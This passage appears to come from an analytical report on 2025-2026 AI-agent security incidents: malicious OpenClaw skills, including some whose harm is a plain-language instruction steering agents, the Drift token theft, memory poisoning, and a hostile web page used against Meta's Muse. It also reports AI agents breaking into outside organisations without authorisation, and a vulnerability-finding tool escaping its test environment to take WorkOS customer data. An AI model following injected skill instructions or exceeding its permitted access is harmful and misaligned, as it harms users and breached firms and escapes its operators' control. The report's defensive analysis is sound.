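Criminals were uploading malicious add-ons, called skills, to OpenClaw's store within about three months of the agent's release. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), more than 230 appeared between 27 January and 1 February 2026. Many posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media. Underhill's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (2026) reports that the security company Koi soon counted 341, of which 335 seemed to belong to a single campaign. Both figures count skills, so the number of victims is unknown.

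A skill in OpenClaw acts with all of the agent's authority, including access to its logged-in accounts. In response to the February reports, the store added two scanners that block skills they recognise as malicious. This was an improvement, but installed skills kept the same authority. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that anyone could download. Another security firm had publicly exposed one of them in March, but it was still available in mid-May because its author had made the file too large for many scanners to examine.

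Two of the five contained no conventional malware. One gave financial advice that steered users towards products that earned its author a commission, and the author could change the recommendations after installation. The other got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before everyone else. A scanner that looks for malicious code has little to find in either, because the harmful part is an instruction in ordinary language.

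OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. It has since begun working with Nvidia to analyse every skill and document what it does. But removing a skill from the store doesn't repair computers where it is already installed. Some of the early skills set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers after the user had deleted the skill.

Salesloft's Drift is a sales and marketing chat agent. Companies connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Drift holds an access token for each connection. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens. In August they used the tokens to export records from one company after another. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen,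 Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the attackers then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. That figure is closer to an upper limit than to a count of confirmed thefts, and nobody has published the total financial cost.

The Drift breach involved no prompt injection, and the agent's model played no part, though articles about the dangers of AI agents often cite it. A monitor that checked every tool call by the agent would not have detected the theft, because the thieves used the tokens directly. The case is better evidence for least privilege, since tokens that expired sooner, or that opened only the records Drift needed, would have been less useful to a thief. It also shows that moving credentials out of the agent and into a vault, one of the better retrofits, helps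 only while the vault is secure.

On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active Drift token, so the stolen ones no longer gave access to Salesforce. They could do this because a token's issuer keeps a list of valid tokens. Few agents keep a similar list of memories, which makes memory harder to clean up. Even with tokens, the first estimate of the damage was too small. On 28 August Google found that the attackers had also taken tokens for email, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

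### Agents that did the breaking in

In most of the largest incidents of 2026, an agent went beyond what its operators had allowed without anyone having attacked it. OpenAI disclosed in the autumn that its models might have got into dozens of outside organisations, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was among those breached. The National's *AI 'less safe' for keeping secrets than most people assume* (2026) also reports that an OpenAI agent doing research broke into Australian government data, and that the intrusion went unnoticed for months. Meta and Google each admitted that one of their models had broken into three companies.

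In October 2026 an AI tool for finding security holes left a researcher's test environment and entered the systems of WorkOS, a login-software company. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), the tool got in through an old internal application that was reachable from the internet, accepted an easily guessed developer credential and did not properly limit the number of requests. It took customers' names and contact details, along with parts of sales and support conversations. WorkOS noticed after five days, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of the system. The researcher came forward, said it had been an accident and reported deleting the data.

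These incidents support the argument for limits outside the model, but they aren't evidence about prompt injection or poisoned memory. Crimes in which attackers use agents as tools aren't evidence about those problems either. For example, *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used agents to automate more than 100 attacks and broke into 27 organisations, which may not have been using agents themselves.

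### How reassuring is "no known abuse"?

None of the demonstrations in the table has a known victim, and neither do later Copilot flaws. ThaiCERT knew of no active exploitation of SearchLeak, Cato found no sign that anyone had abused ReLeak, and Breached.Company, a site that covers data breaches, reports no exploitation of CoSnitch. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in ITPro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that attackers aren't yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most examples come from researchers. The 31 companies Microsoft identified are an exception, but they were planting advertisements.

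Some vendors also made changes that covered more than one attack route. Anthropic lowered the authority of memory files. OpenAI offers an optional Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT that restricts outside connections and disables or limits features such as live browsing. Check Point researchers found a bypass, which OpenAI patched, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

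Meta gave each user of its Muse assistant a separate virtual machine, kept credentials away from the agent and monitored outgoing traffic. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that researchers still used a hostile web page to read and change a user's stored memories, and eventually to reach the credentials. But they didn't get from one user's machine to another's, which limited the harm to the user they attacked.

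Vendors' good record partly reflects how flaws are reported. Researchers usually wait for a repair before they publish, so published demonstrations mostly involve flaws that vendors fixed in time. They leave out flaws that nobody has found or that only criminals have found. Repair times are counted from when a researcher writes to the vendor, but customers may have been exposed since the feature's launch. Many of the researchers also work for companies that sell protection, which gives them a reason to pick famous products and give the flaws memorable names.

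A report of "no known abuse" also depends on somebody having looked. WorkOS took five days to notice a mass download, and the Australian intrusion lasted months. A poisoned memory is much harder to notice. Microsoft (2026) warned in June that such attacks show up in a different context from the one where they began, which makes them harder to investigate. If a firm's agent pays a fraudster in July because an email in June poisoned its memory, the firm may well record ordinary invoice fraud and never check the agent's notes, in which case the incident would not appear in any list of AI incidents.

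Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases either, because that would require knowing how many products researchers tested without success, how many attacks criminals tried and how many people were exposed. Radware puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, so even a very rare attack could have many victims, but the reports don't establish whether there have been any. Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the store's first weeks. One campaign produced nearly all of the 341 malicious skills that Koi found, so a share like that may reflect one group's activity more than the risk of a typical download.

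Incident databases can add their own errors. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, puts the number of companies involved at over 50, but Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies.
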